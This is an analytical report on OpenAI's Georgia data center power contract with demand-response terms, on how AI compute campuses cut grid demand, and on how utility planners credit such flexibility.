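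The commission was already considering flexibility when it approved the new plants. Perkins Coie's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion* (2026) notes that the December agreement required the utility to explore flexible service for large customers and report within 120 days. OpenAI's commitment may have grown out of that work. But Georgia Power did not reduce the 9,885 MW in the August statement, and the $15 promise depends on finding customers for all of that capacity.

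The demand response is most likely to affect how much Georgia Power builds next. If the utility's planners decide they need to supply only 2,210 MW to the campus at the peak, they will have up to 1,000 MW to offer another customer without building more. The December expansion costs about $1.6 million per megawatt to build, so avoiding a full gigawatt of similar capacity would save roughly $1.6 billion in construction, and more over the life of the plants. The planners would probably count less than the full amount, and how much less depends partly on the secret terms. Georgia Power's 2028 resource plan should give the first good evidence of their decision.

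There is even less evidence that flexibility moved up the connection date. In its July release, Georgia Power credited the demand response with better reliability and lower spending on generation, but didn't mention an earlier start. After the approval, Peacock said that substations and transmission lines take a while to build and that the project was still in its early stages. The county also had to review the site plan. Without knowing when the campus could have connected with fully firm service, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether OpenAI gained any time.

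### The risk to other customers

The most complete case against the contract came before its approval, in an August letter to the commission from the environmental group NRDC (2026), the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy. The groups asked the staff to object. They could not read the contract, so they described what it should contain.

They worried most that Georgia Power would build equipment with a life of 30 years or more for a customer that might leave sooner. They asked for a term of at least 20 years, a minimum bill based on at least 80% of contracted capacity, and exit fees covering the minimum payments for the remaining months. They cited Meta's data center in Louisiana. They wrote that Meta sold 80% of its ownership of the data center on the day it won approval for three new gas plants, in a deal that could let it leave in as little as four years.

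OpenAI's 25-year agreement is longer than the groups wanted, and the commission's rules already require a departing customer to pay its remaining minimum bills. The groups also wanted collateral, in cash or irrevocable letters of credit, in case the customer could not pay. As a benchmark, they cited Virginia, where regulators approved collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt for the utility Dominion, with discounts of up to 70% for customers with good credit. At that rate, a 3,210 MW campus would require about $4.8 billion in collateral, or $1.4 billion with the largest discount. The amount OpenAI has posted is secret.

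Georgia Power replies that new large customers pay more than it costs to serve them. Its chief executive, Kim Greene, said that data centers "are paying more so families and small businesses can pay less." Peacock added that if a large customer leaves early, the company will not ask residential and small business customers to make up the lost revenue. He also defended the secrecy, arguing that disclosure would hurt the utility's ability to compete and eventually hurt ratepayers. Large customers in Georgia can choose their power supplier, so Georgia Power does compete for their business, but that hardly explains why the public should not know how many hours a year a campus can be asked to cut back.

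The promise about early departures only partly addresses the critics' main concern. Georgia Power and the staff defined the shortfall as the amount by which the forecast cost of serving all the large data centers together exceeds their total revenue. If one campus closes, surplus revenue from the others covers the gap first. The promised savings also come from that surplus, so a departure could reduce households' savings without triggering the guarantee.

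The definition also relies on forecast costs, so if a gas plant built for data centers runs a billion dollars over budget, the excess is not part of the shortfall that the utility has promised to keep off ordinary bills. The commissioners would have to decide whether to let Georgia Power charge households for it. They could refuse, since the general rule is that existing customers should not bear any of the costs of adding large ones.

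The August statement also did not settle how Georgia will divide the cost of new plants among its customers. The current method is based on how much each class of customer draws at the system's peak in each month. NRDC and its allies warned that this method could assign households roughly half the cost of new generation needed because of a data center. Flexibility might make this worse, because a campus that cut its use during those twelve monthly peaks would lower its own share of the cost, unless the minimum bill or a new method made up for it.

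After the approval, Maggie Shober, research director of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, said in the alliance's *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract* (2026) that the statement did not explain how Georgia Power calculates the cost of serving data centers. She also asked what would happen if the campus needed less power than planned and the utility could not find another buyer.

Hubbard compared the new guarantee to a promissory note that a future commission will have to enforce. Georgia Power is due to file its next base rate case on 1 July 2028. Enforcing the guarantee will take three of the commission's five votes, and two of those seats, including Hubbard's, were on the ballot in November 2026.

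## How a compute campus reduces its power demand

A campus can draw less power from the grid by computing less, or by computing as usual and getting some of its power from on-site batteries or generators. The utility's meter shows the same drop either way, and the technology industry counts both as flexibility. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, lists discharging storage and "using paired generation" alongside shifting computing work. OpenAI refers only to "campus flexibility" and doesn't specify which method a campus should use.

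Whether a campus computes less or runs diesel generators affects its neighbors. Computing less requires no fuel to replace the grid power, while the generators pollute the air at the site and need an air permit that allows this use.

| Method | Typical response | How long it can last | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping chip power | Seconds | Hours | Slower computing | Deep caps slow work sharply |
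| Pausing training | About a minute, longer for very large jobs | Hours or days | Lost computing time | Deadlines, and the time to save and restart |
| Delaying batch work | Seconds to minutes | Hours | Late results | The backlog has to run eventually |
| Moving user requests | Minutes | Hours | Spare chips elsewhere | Other regions' capacity, and delay to users |
| Discharging batteries | Under a second | 2–4 hours | Buying the batteries | They must recharge |
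| Running generators | Seconds to minutes | As long as the fuel lasts | Fuel and upkeep | Air permits |

### Computing less

Most of the power in an AI data center goes to its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the computing. An operator can set a maximum wattage for each GPU, and the chip lowers its voltage and clock speed to stay under it. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tried this on Nvidia's A100, a chip rated at about 400 watts. Caps near the rating slowed the work modestly, but lower caps slowed it much more. Mid-range caps slowed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, more than fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model) or inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Pre-training would otherwise be the obvious work for a company like OpenAI to slow, because no user is waiting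 for it to finish.

To cut power further, the operator can pause jobs. Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's values and its place in the training, so a paused job can resume from there. If the power has to drop before a new save finishes, the job loses its progress since the last one. Colangelo and colleagues treat the overhead of checkpointing as negligible, because grid events are rare and training jobs often run for days or weeks. That is reasonable for the jobs they tested, the largest of which used 64 GPUs. In a run on 100,000 GPUs, every minute of saving and reloading would use up more than 1,600 GPU-hours.

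It is also hard to slow only part of a run of that size. Each GPU computes a share of each step, and the GPUs must exchange results before any of them can begin the next one. If the operator caps the power of a third of them, the rest finish early and wait, so the whole run slows to the pace of the capped chips. Removing that third means dividing the work again among the remaining chips, usually after restarting from a checkpoint. In practice, the operator has to cap every chip equally or stop the entire run. Stopping it cuts demand by more than 100 MW almost at once, which can disturb the grid unless batteries or software smooth the change.

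Batch work is easier to delay because it consists of many separate tasks with loose deadlines. Bisnow reports that Google's first data center demand response, which included arrangements with utilities in Belgium and Taiwan, postponed jobs such as processing YouTube videos. Google has since extended the method to machine learning. Google's *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* announces 1,000 MW of demand response in the company's long-term energy contracts. E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* counts five such contracts with utilities across the South and Midwest. OpenAI has promised as much demand response from one campus, and both companies' figures are contractual maximums.

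User requests can't be delayed, but a company with several data centers can send them to another site. That site needs a copy of the model, enough idle chips, and a grid with power to spare. Total electricity use hardly falls, since most of the work moves to the other site.

### Replacing grid power on the site

A battery can supply part of a campus's power quickly enough that the computers are not affected. Sharma Frank, who advises the flexibility software company Emerald AI, suggests placing one next to the load "so the load itself does not need to curtail." Batteries typically discharge for only two to four hours, according to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius.

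The batteries then have to recharge, which adds to the campus's demand. Suppose a campus with a 3,210 MW contract is running at 2,700 MW and has used 4,000 MWh from its batteries. With losses of about 15%, it needs about 4,700 MWh to refill them. Charging with the remaining 510 MW of its contract would take over nine hours. In a long freeze, the batteries might not be full before the next peak.

Data centers already keep batteries to bridge the seconds before backup generators start, but these are usually much too small for a four-hour cut. Developers are beginning to design data centers around larger batteries. Verrus, for example, plans to use batteries instead of diesel generators, according to *How to build a more flexible, quieter, less obnoxious data center* (Roberts, 2026), an interview with the company's head. However, both of its proposed sites, in Michigan and Oregon, face fierce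 local opposition. *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Nvidia now sets technical requirements for batteries at AI data centers.

Generators can supply power for longer than batteries, and many data centers already own them. But regulators usually permit diesel backup units on the assumption that they will seldom run, and the permits commonly cap annual operating hours. A utility's request to reduce demand may not count as an emergency. Gas turbines built to run regularly need a more demanding permit. Cleaner fuel would help a little. A Dallas project in EPRI's DCFlex initiative compares conventional diesel with a renewable fuel made from vegetable oil.

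### From the utility's signal to full power

A reduction begins when the utility or grid operator sends a message. In the system that *Power-Flexible AI Factories* describes, the message includes the notice period, the target in kilowatts or as a percentage, the length of the event, and how fast power must fall and later rise.

Software then decides which jobs to slow. Emerald AI's program, Conductor, gets each job's priority from the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips. Its first trial used four priority tiers. The top tier allowed no loss of performance, and the other three allowed average losses of up to 10%, 25% and 50% over three to six hours. Conductor can mainly slow the most flexible jobs, which affects the fewest users, or spread the slowdown across jobs in proportion to what each can tolerate.

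The control software predicts how much power each cap or pause will save, sends the commands, and compares the result with power readings taken every few seconds. It has to keep adjusting because jobs start and finish during the event.

A campus must control its return to full power as carefully as the cut. If every paused job restarted at once, the campus could briefly draw more power than it had before the cut, just as the grid was recovering. The Arizona utilities in the first trial required power to return gradually over 15 minutes and stay below its level before the cut.

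### The Phoenix trial

Emerald AI, Oracle, Nvidia and the utility Salt River Project ran that trial in 2025 on 256 A100 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. The chips would draw about 100 kilowatts at full power. On both 1 May and 3 May, at the expected evening or late-day peaks of two local utilities, the cluster met a requirement to cut its power by 25% and hold it there for three hours. In a reenactment of a 2020 California power shortage, it cut its power by 15% and then by a further 10%.

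Colangelo and colleagues report that no job slowed by more than its tier allowed in 33 experiments covering 212 jobs. But the team assigned the tiers itself, on advice from industry partners, so the result doesn't show that paying customers would accept them. Before the events, the team also measured how each job responded to power limits, which made the software's task easier.

Even so, the trial persuaded people who had heard data center owners refuse to consider any cut in power use. EPRI's Anuja Ratnayake told Latitude Media that a large reduction "without taking the entire workload to zero" was a major change for the sector (*Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*).

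### London, and from Virginia to Chicago

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. In December 2025, Emerald AI ran 96 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs, drawing about 130 kilowatts, for five days at a London data center owned by Nebius. EPRI and the British network company National Grid sent signals for 22 events, some without warning. Conductor was not given the job schedule in advance.

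One surprise test was modeled on a lightning strike in August 2019, after which two British power plants lost 1,380 MW within seconds and automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers. The cluster reduced its power by 30% in 40 seconds, and by 40% in about a minute in another test. This is slower than industrial batteries, which can respond in under a second, though the white paper on the trial likens the two. It is still fast enough for many emergency programs.

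The longer events matter more for a heat wave. The cluster held reductions of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours, longer than most batteries could. During the ten-hour event, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance because lower-priority jobs absorbed the loss. The cluster also responded to several signals within a ten-hour period, so it could help more than once in a day.

EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* notes that the operators had taken the cluster out of production for the test, although Williams and colleagues describe "production conditions." A scheduler picked jobs at random to imitate a working data center. Most were fine-tuning runs on fairly small models, and none had a customer deadline.

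Williams and colleagues also moved requests between two Oracle data centers, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, each with a 60-kilowatt cluster of 80 GPUs. During a winter peak, the team lowered the power limit on every Ashburn GPU to 375 watts over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. Software sent about 10% of the requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. A benchmarking program generated the requests, although the paper calls them "live inference traffic." Users of the Ashburn cluster would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to start, a delay few people would notice.

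Moving work from Ashburn to Chicago could relieve an overloaded line in Virginia, but it would help much less if PJM as a whole were short of generation, because both places are in PJM's territory.

### EPRI's other sites

Sweeney (2025) lists three initial DCFlex sites, chosen from 13 proposals. Besides Phoenix, they are a site in Paris and a Google data center in Lenoir, North Carolina, where Google and Duke Energy are testing flexible cloud computing. The Paris project instead concerns whether a data center can stay connected through a brief grid fault.

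EPRI (2026) added six projects in February. Three are the Dallas, London and Ashburn–Chicago tests. The others are:

- a Chicago project on real-time power control, in a simulated production environment;
- a Texas project that uses AI to control computing and cooling together;
- a data center under construction in Manassas, Virginia, with flexibility built into a commercial-scale design.

EPRI Journal (2025) described the plan as five to ten "large-scale" demonstration sites, but EPRI calls the London test small-scale. EPRI scheduled another test, the Aurora Project, for late 2026, with nearly 100 MW of flexible load. Aurora, presumably the Manassas site, would be over 700 times the size of the London cluster but only a tenth of what OpenAI has promised in Georgia.

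Results from tests outside DCFlex vary more widely. Acun (2026) simulated data centers running a mix of training and inference, and found reductions of up to 20% in emergency programs, well below London's 40%. It also found flexibility of 18% to 55% of average power in regulation service, in which a customer continually adjusts its demand up and down to help balance the grid.

The largest reported power cut comes from the companies selling the equipment. Barchart's *Joint test proves GPU-based workloads can be real-time grid resources*, a company release, reports that servers responded to California market signals in under 20 milliseconds and used up to 75% less electricity while maintaining their workloads. A busy server can't do the same work on a quarter of the power, so probably either the chips were lightly loaded or the deepest cuts were brief.

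### How far the results carry over to a gigawatt

OpenAI's 1,000 MW is 31% of the Georgia campus's contracted demand, within the range of reductions that the London cluster achieved. Power capping should also work at roughly the same speed on the campus, because each chip can apply its limit independently and the software can send the commands in parallel.

The mix of work is a bigger problem. The London cluster ran dozens of jobs on 96 GPUs, so Conductor could nearly always pause something. A gigawatt campus might devote most of its chips to one synchronized run, and if that run had top priority, there would be little else to cut. OpenAI could keep enough lower-priority work on the campus to cut instead, or accept that its most important run will sometimes stop.

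The Phoenix and London trials measured power at the chips or server racks, while a utility bills and plans for everything behind the campus's meter, including cooling. Pumps and chillers use less power when the chips produce less heat, but not immediately. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a large deployment would need to control computing, cooling and the building's electrical systems together.

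Prediction errors also become more serious. The Phoenix software's power estimates were typically off by 4.5%. On a campus drawing 3,210 MW, that would be about 145 MW, as much as a small power plant produces. Errors across many separate jobs would partly cancel out, but errors in a single large run would not. A campus could allow for these errors by reducing its power demand more than the utility asked.

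### A four-hour cut of 1,000 MW

A campus that cuts its grid demand by 1,000 MW for four hours draws 4,000 MWh less from the grid. It has to do without that energy or supply it on site.

Suppose a campus goes without 1,000 MW for four hours. The London cluster used about 1.35 kilowatts per GPU, including the rest of the server equipment, so 1,000 MW would run roughly 740,000 GPUs, and pausing them would lose about 3 million GPU-hours. Both figures would be somewhat lower after allowing for the power used for cooling. If a GPU-hour is worth $4, an assumption roughly in line with rental prices, the lost computing is worth about $12 million. Slightly limiting the power of more chips, instead of pausing fewer of them, would reduce the loss.

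A campus may be able to do some of the lost work later. Kim, Dong and Xie, in *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center*, model two cases for data centers that cut demand between 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. In the "pause" case the data center never makes up the energy, while in the "shift" case it uses more power later. A campus can shift work only if it has spare capacity afterward. The campus running at 2,700 MW under a 3,210 MW contract could make up 4,000 MWh in about eight hours, if it had enough idle chips. A campus that is always full would have to drop the work or delay something else.

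Batteries that supplied the 4,000 MWh would avoid the loss and cost $800 million, assuming $200 per kilowatt-hour of storage. With diesel, the campus would need about 400 generators of 2.5 MW each. A large generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so one event would consume about 280,000 gallons and release nearly 2,900 metric tons of carbon dioxide.

The cheapest method depends on how often the utility asks the campus to cut its demand. If it asked for one four-hour cut a year, pausing work would be far cheaper than buying batteries. At about five cuts a year, the two would cost roughly the same over a 15-year battery life, before interest and anything the batteries earned at other times. The number of cuts is one of the terms that Georgia Power has kept secret.

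### Idle chips against earlier power

At $50 per megawatt-hour, a campus that used 4,000 MWh less would save $200,000 on electricity, far less than the $12 million in computing it would lose. An ordinary demand response payment may not cover the difference, but the value of an earlier grid connection could.

Colangelo and colleagues cite research on data centers that cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. If the operator paused the affected chips completely for all 200 hours, they would be idle for 1,000 hours over five years. Connecting those chips six weeks earlier would make up for the lost time. If only 31% of the Georgia campus was subject to cuts, opening the whole campus two weeks earlier would be enough.

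The possible gain is much larger than that. Kim and colleagues estimate that their approach, in which planners approve sites and operating limits in advance, could bring first power 3.5 to 4 years sooner. They call the durations illustrative, and the benefit comes from the whole process, not just the data center's flexibility. A company might also be able to use its chips elsewhere while it waited. Still, idle computing costs little enough that getting power even modestly sooner would justify it. The harder part for OpenAI is getting a utility to promise the earlier date.

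### Whether customers still need "five nines"

Geman reported that OpenAI's John McCarrick doubts anybody still defends "five nines," the standard of 99.999% uptime. That standard allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so a single four-hour shutdown would use up more than 45 years of the allowance.

A data center can cut part of its power use without shutting down. Availability can refer to the power supply, each server or the service a customer uses, and these don't have to fail together. The Uptime Institute's widely used tiers rate a data center on whether its power and cooling can withstand maintenance and equipment failures. The operator of a highly rated data center can still pause a training run. If 31% of the Georgia campus went idle, OpenAI could use the rest to keep answering users.

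McCarrick's remark is convincing for training and batch work, which can often tolerate a few hours' delay, but it goes too far for services that people or businesses use in real time. In Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues left real-time inference, streaming and model serving untouched, and they concede that customers with strict requirements may refuse to let one site slow their work. They expect that operators will have to offer lower prices or better access to chips in return for flexibility.

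OpenAI has an advantage over a landlord that rents space to banks and hospitals, because it can delay its own research before it slows a customer's work. That advantage shrinks as more of the campus goes to serving users, many of whom will be sending requests from work on the hot afternoons when Georgia Power is most likely to need the gigawatt.

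## Counting flexible demand when planning power plants

When planners decide how much generation to build, the number of a campus's flexible megawatts they count depends on when the region is likely to run short of power, how long the shortage would last, and how much they trust the campus to respond.

### How much capacity a utility needs

Planners use a computer model of the whole system to work out how much capacity it needs. *Resource Adequacy with Large Loads* (Schwartz and Stenclik, 2026) describes models that simulate thousands of combinations of weather and plant breakdowns to estimate how often demand would exceed supply. If shortfalls occur more often than the one-day-in-ten-years standard allows, the system needs more capacity. The reserve margin is the capacity a system must hold above its forecast peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. A utility with a forecast peak of 20,000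 MW and a 12% margin needs 22,400 MW of capacity.

Few resources count toward that total at their full rating, because plants break down and solar panels produce nothing after dark. To find a resource's capacity credit, planners start with a system that just meets the standard and add the resource, which makes shortfalls rarer. They then add demand until shortfalls are as common as before. If adding 1,000 MW of the resource lets the system serve another 700 MW of demand, its credit is 70%. Engineers call this measure effective load-carrying capability.

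Planners can test a campus's promise to cut demand in the same way, once their model includes the limits on how long and how often it can be asked to cut. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) notes that the credit depends on the system's other resources and its pattern of demand, so the same contract could earn different credits in Georgia and Ohio.

### Two ways to count a campus

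Suppose a 3,000 MW campus connects to the 20,000 MW system. If the campus takes firm service for all its demand, the forecast peak rises to 23,000 MW and the capacity requirement rises by 3,360 MW to 25,760 MW.

If the campus agrees to cut its demand by 1,000 MW when asked, planners can either subtract that amount from the forecast peak or leave the forecast unchanged and list the cut as a resource, alongside the power plants.

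| Treatment of the campus | Peak counted (MW) | Requirement (MW) | Credit for the cut (MW) | Other capacity needed (MW) | Saving (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firm | 23,000 | 25,760 | 0 | 25,760 | – |
| Subtract 1,000 MW | 22,000 | 24,640 | 0 | 24,640 | 1,120 |
| Subtract 700 MW (70% credit) | 22,300 | 24,976 | 0 | 24,976 | 784 |
| List as a resource at 70% credit | 23,000 | 25,760 | 700 | 25,060 | 700 |

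Subtracting 1,000 MW from demand saves 1,120 MW of capacity because the utility no longer has to hold a 12% reserve for that demand. If planners trust only 70% of the cut, they subtract 700 MW and save 784 MW. Listing the same cut as a resource saves 700 MW, since the utility still holds the reserve. Even if planners subtract the full 1,000 MW, the campus adds 2,240 MW to the requirement.

According to Schwartz and Stenclik, the two methods leave the system equally reliable but differ in who benefits. Subtraction spreads the saving over all customers, while a credit goes to the campus, which can use it to meet part of its own capacity obligation. In practice, the methods can give different totals, as they do here, unless planners adjust the margin to match.

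Subtracting flexible demand from peak demand can save only slightly more capacity than listing it as demand response. *Shift or curtail?* (2026), a modelling study, uses PJM's ratings for its 2027/28 capacity auction. PJM discounts its plants' stated capacity for the risk that they will fail, to about 78% on average. Because these discounts already cover much of the risk, PJM requires discounted capacity equal to only 94% of peak demand. Subtracting 1,000 MW from the peak would therefore save 940 MW of discounted capacity, and listing it as ordinary demand response, which PJM credits at 91%, would save 910 MW.

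Some businesses already save money by using less power at peak times, without signing a firm commitment. Calpine Energy Solutions' *The Grid's Hidden Potential* (2026) describes a program that warns customers of likely peak days. Those who cut back during the hours of highest demand pay lower capacity charges the following year. Planners can't postpone a power plant because of these voluntary cuts, although later forecasts may reflect them.

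Data centers also have to commit early to cutting their power use. Schwartz and Stenclik point out that a customer can usually keep drawing power once connected, and they cite Brattle's estimate that AI computing is worth more than $10,000 per MWh. Few utilities would pay a data center that much to use less power. Before construction, however, a utility can offer the data center a share of what it saves by not building power plants.

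Nevada shows how large the credit can be. GridLab's *Bringing Data Center Flexibility into Resource Adequacy Planning*, a study with Telos Energy, tested the resource method on the utility NV Energy. *How DOE's Proposed Large Load Interconnection Process Could Unlock the Benefits* (Farmer, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1,000 MW load that gave up 0.3% of its annual use earned a credit of 862 MW. Canary Media reported that NV Energy could save hundreds of millions of dollars if its planned data centers agreed to be flexible and planners accounted for this from the start.

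### The Duke estimate of spare capacity

The best-known estimate of how much flexible demand the US could add comes from Norris and colleagues at Duke. They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal within their areas. Together they serve about 95% of peak demand in the continental US. The team took each area's highest summer and winter demand in those years as a ceiling, assuming that planners had already prepared to supply that much.

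They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any energy above the ceiling as curtailed. For each area, they found the size of new load whose average annual curtailment over the nine years equaled a chosen share of the energy it would use running at full power all year.

| Share of annual energy curtailed | New load (GW) | Equivalent hours at full load | Hours a year with some curtailment | Average event (hours) |
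|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 22 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 44 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 88 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | 438 | 1,848 | 4.5 |

For a 1,000 MW campus, 0.25% of its maximum annual electricity use is 21,900 MWh, or about 22 hours at full power. In the study, the campus would spread this reduction over 85 hours, cutting its load by about a quarter on average. It would keep at least half its power in all but 12 of those hours.

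At 0.5% curtailment, PJM has the most room for new demand (18 GW), followed by the Midwestern grid operator MISO (15 GW), ERCOT in Texas (10 GW), SPP on the Great Plains (10 GW) and Southern Company (8 GW). At 0.25%, Southern has room for 6.4 GW, half of which OpenAI's Effingham County campus would use. At 1%, PJM has room for 23.6 GW, less than the 30 GW of data center growth in its most widely cited forecast for 2030.

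Areas with sharp seasonal peaks tend to have the most room for their size, because much of their capacity sits idle for the rest of the year. Curtailment would also come at different times of year, with 92% falling in winter in California and 92% in summer for Arizona Public Service.

The study leaves out transmission limits, which could rule out many sites. It also ignores how quickly power plants can start and change their output, and it treats the time of highest demand as the time of greatest risk. That assumption is becoming less accurate as solar power grows, because a grid may now be shortest of power after sunset. Averaging over nine years also hides the bad years, which planners have to prepare for.

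Some of the omissions lower the estimate of spare capacity. For example, Norris and colleagues did not count the reserves that utilities hold above their past peaks. Even so, they caution that their results are not an accurate estimate of how much load the system can add, and that the country will still need new plants and lines. Other growth in demand would also use up some of that spare capacity.

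### How deep the cuts have to go

The technology industry often quotes the study in a simplified form. NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* says data centers can unlock 100 GW by cutting their use by 25% for two hours at a time, for less than 200 hours a year. These figures are close to the study's averages at 0.5% curtailment. But a campus that could never cut more than 25% wouldn't fit under the ceiling, because it has to stop drawing power altogether when existing demand alone reaches the ceiling.

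Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) make this objection with a more detailed model in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*. (Johnson and Blanford work at EPRI.) The model simulates power plants, storage and transfers between 16 US regions for every hour of a year. They held the power plants and batteries at 2024 levels, added new load, and had the model place that load where it would cause the least curtailment.

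Johnson and colleagues find that 100 GW of new load requires curtailing 0.5% of its annual energy, almost exactly the Duke result. At 50 GW, curtailment is below 0.1%, occurs in an average of 16 hours a year, and never lasts more than eight hours at a time. Yet in 14 of the 16 regions, the new load has to fall by more than 90% in at least one of those hours. A contract that specified curtailment only as a share of annual energy would not show how deep the cuts could be. As the paper points out, 0.25% could mean one complete 22-hour outage or 175 hours with a 12.5% reduction.

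In September 2026, an alliance that includes Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia claimed that flexible operation could fit about 100 GW onto the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues think their cases support about half that, after accounting for practical limits on curtailment and the effects on the power system. The gap is larger if data centers are built where developers have announced them. The South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, would then get about 13 GW of new data centers by 2030, compared with less than 4 GW in the model. Without new power plants, the 13 GW would face more than 550 hours of curtailment a year.

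The finding about depth assumes that every region had exactly the capacity it needed in 2024. Shallower cuts could be enough in a region with a surplus. The paper calls its estimates upper bounds because the model leaves out local power lines and uses only one year of weather, but this assumption tends to make the estimates too low. The objection is strongest in places already short of capacity, such as PJM.

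OpenAI's Georgia campus could still draw 2,210 MW after its largest cut in demand. To avoid needing any new grid capacity, the campus would have to be able to shut down completely or supply its own power. Johnson and colleagues note that self-supply may only move the new capacity from the utility's side of the meter to the customer's.

### What lowers the credit

Resources that can respond for only a few hours are less useful in long shortages. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Credit of Data-Centre Flexibility*, modeled Great Britain's power system in 2035, where more than four-fifths of the unmet demand came in shortages lasting over four hours. Computing that operators could delay by up to eight hours had a capacity credit of about 25%, compared with about 14% for a four-hour delay, 12% for four-hour batteries and 3% for short-duration backup batteries.

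These figures are far below Nevada's 86%, probably because both the grid and the terms differ. In the British model, delayed work has to run within hours, possibly during the same shortage. A campus that dropped the work instead of delaying it would do better. The British result is a reason for planners not to assume that a data center would be worth most of its stated megawatts in a three-day freeze.

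A rigid schedule also performs badly. Ren and colleagues tested a service that cut demand every winter weekday from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. It shifted more than 20 times as much work as the eight-hour option but reduced unmet demand by less than a third as much, because most of the cuts came on evenings when the grid had plenty of power. Georgia Power's right to choose when to call on OpenAI is more useful than a fixed schedule.

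The credit per campus also falls as more campuses make the same offer. Suppose demand on the hottest day climbs steadily from 17,000 MW to 20,000 MW and then falls back, spending nine hours above 17,000 MW. It is above 19,000 MW for only three hours, so one 1,000 MW campus with a four-hour limit can remove that part of the peak. To keep demand from exceeding 17,000 MW, the utility has to remove 13,500 MWh. Three such campuses can provide only 12,000 MWh, even with perfect scheduling, so the third is worth less than the first under an identical contract.

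Johnson and colleagues find the same pattern across the country. A typical region's longest event grows from 5 hours when the US adds 50 GW to 13 hours at 100 GW and 26 hours at 150 GW. Campuses may also fail at the same time if they use the same control software, or if several companies try to move work to the same neighboring region.

Limits on calls have a similar effect. A campus could use up its allowed cuts in a hot July and have none left for a January freeze. Norris and colleagues cite interruptible programs at two California utilities that allow no more than 180 hours of cuts a year or ten events a month. The 180 hours would just cover their 0.5% case, which needs 177, but not their 1% case. If a utility builds enough plants for most conditions, it may need far fewer calls. *Bringing Data Center Flexibility into Resource Adequacy Planning* (2026), a presentation from the Energy Systems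 Integration Group (ESIG), suggests reserving flexibility for events that might come a couple of times a year or less.

Finally, planners have to allow for the chance that the campus doesn't respond. *Shift or curtail?* gives data center flexibility a credit of 50%, compared with 91% for PJM's existing demand response. The 50% is a modelling assumption, because no gigawatt campus has a performance record from which to calculate a credit.

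### Proving that the cut happened

Demand response programs often measure a cut against a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would have used otherwise. The utility might average the customer's demand at the same hour on several recent days. If a data center campus averaged 2,500 MW on those days and draws 1,500 MW during a demand response event, the utility records a cut of 1,000 MW.

Baselines are easy to calculate, but Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* (2026) warns that they tend to fail when customers change their behavior in extreme conditions, which is when capacity matters most. At an AI campus, demand may fall simply because a training run ends, so the utility could pay for a cut that would have happened anyway. An operator could also delay routine maintenance until after the baseline days to make its normal demand look higher.

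A contract can avoid the estimate by setting a fixed maximum draw, like the one discussed earlier for the Georgia campus. During an event, the 3,000 MW campus in the example would have to stay at or below 2,000 MW, and the utility would only need to read the meter to check compliance.

Planners can underestimate demand by mixing the two methods. If they forecast that the campus will normally draw 2,500 MW and then subtract a 1,000 MW cut, they will plan for 1,500 MW. The contract still allows the campus to draw 2,000 MW, so the system could be 500 MW short even if the customer keeps its promise.

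Testing shows whether the campus can reach the limit and stay there. A one-hour test in April reveals little about an eight-hour event in January, especially if the campus relies on batteries or on generators that have to start in the cold. A useful test would last as long as the longest event in the contract and take place at short notice during the peak season.

Telemetry, a live feed of meter readings to the grid's control room, lets operators see within seconds if the campus is slow to respond, so they can call on another resource. If they relied on a monthly bill, they would learn of the failure too late to do this.

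Penalties have to be high enough to affect the decision to keep computing. The earlier estimate of $12 million for a four-hour, 1,000 MW cut works out to $3,000 per MWh of lost work. At Brattle's $10,000 per MWh, the same cut would lose $40 million of work. Farmer and colleagues collected estimates ranging from about $750 to $250,000 per MWh, so a penalty that is high enough for one campus could be trivial for another. A utility could instead require a switch that lets it disconnect part of the campus directly. That is more dependable than a fine, but the control system would have to lower the load gradually where it could, to avoid causing a new disturbance.

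### How demand response has performed

Planners have long worked with other flexible customers. Norris and colleagues report that in 2023, US grid operators' programs had 33 GW of registered demand response and utilities' retail programs had 31 GW, with some overlap. Most of the retail capacity came from businesses and factories. Registered capacity is the amount customers have promised to provide, and emergencies have shown that the actual response can differ greatly from it.

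Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, is the best-known example in PJM. At the worst point, nearly a quarter of the region's generating capacity was out of service, much of it gas-fired. PJM called on demand response on 23 and 24 December and got much less than it expected. The date probably explains part of the shortfall, since many factories and offices had already closed for Christmas and had little left to turn off. An empty factory whose contract set a fixed maximum draw would have complied without reducing its demand any further.

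An AI campus would probably have been running that weekend, so it would at least have had demand to cut. Power plants also failed during the storm, so planners should compare flexible demand with how plants actually perform in the cold. But a customer's registered megawatts are a poor guide to its credit unless planners know how much power it will be using when it is asked to cut back.

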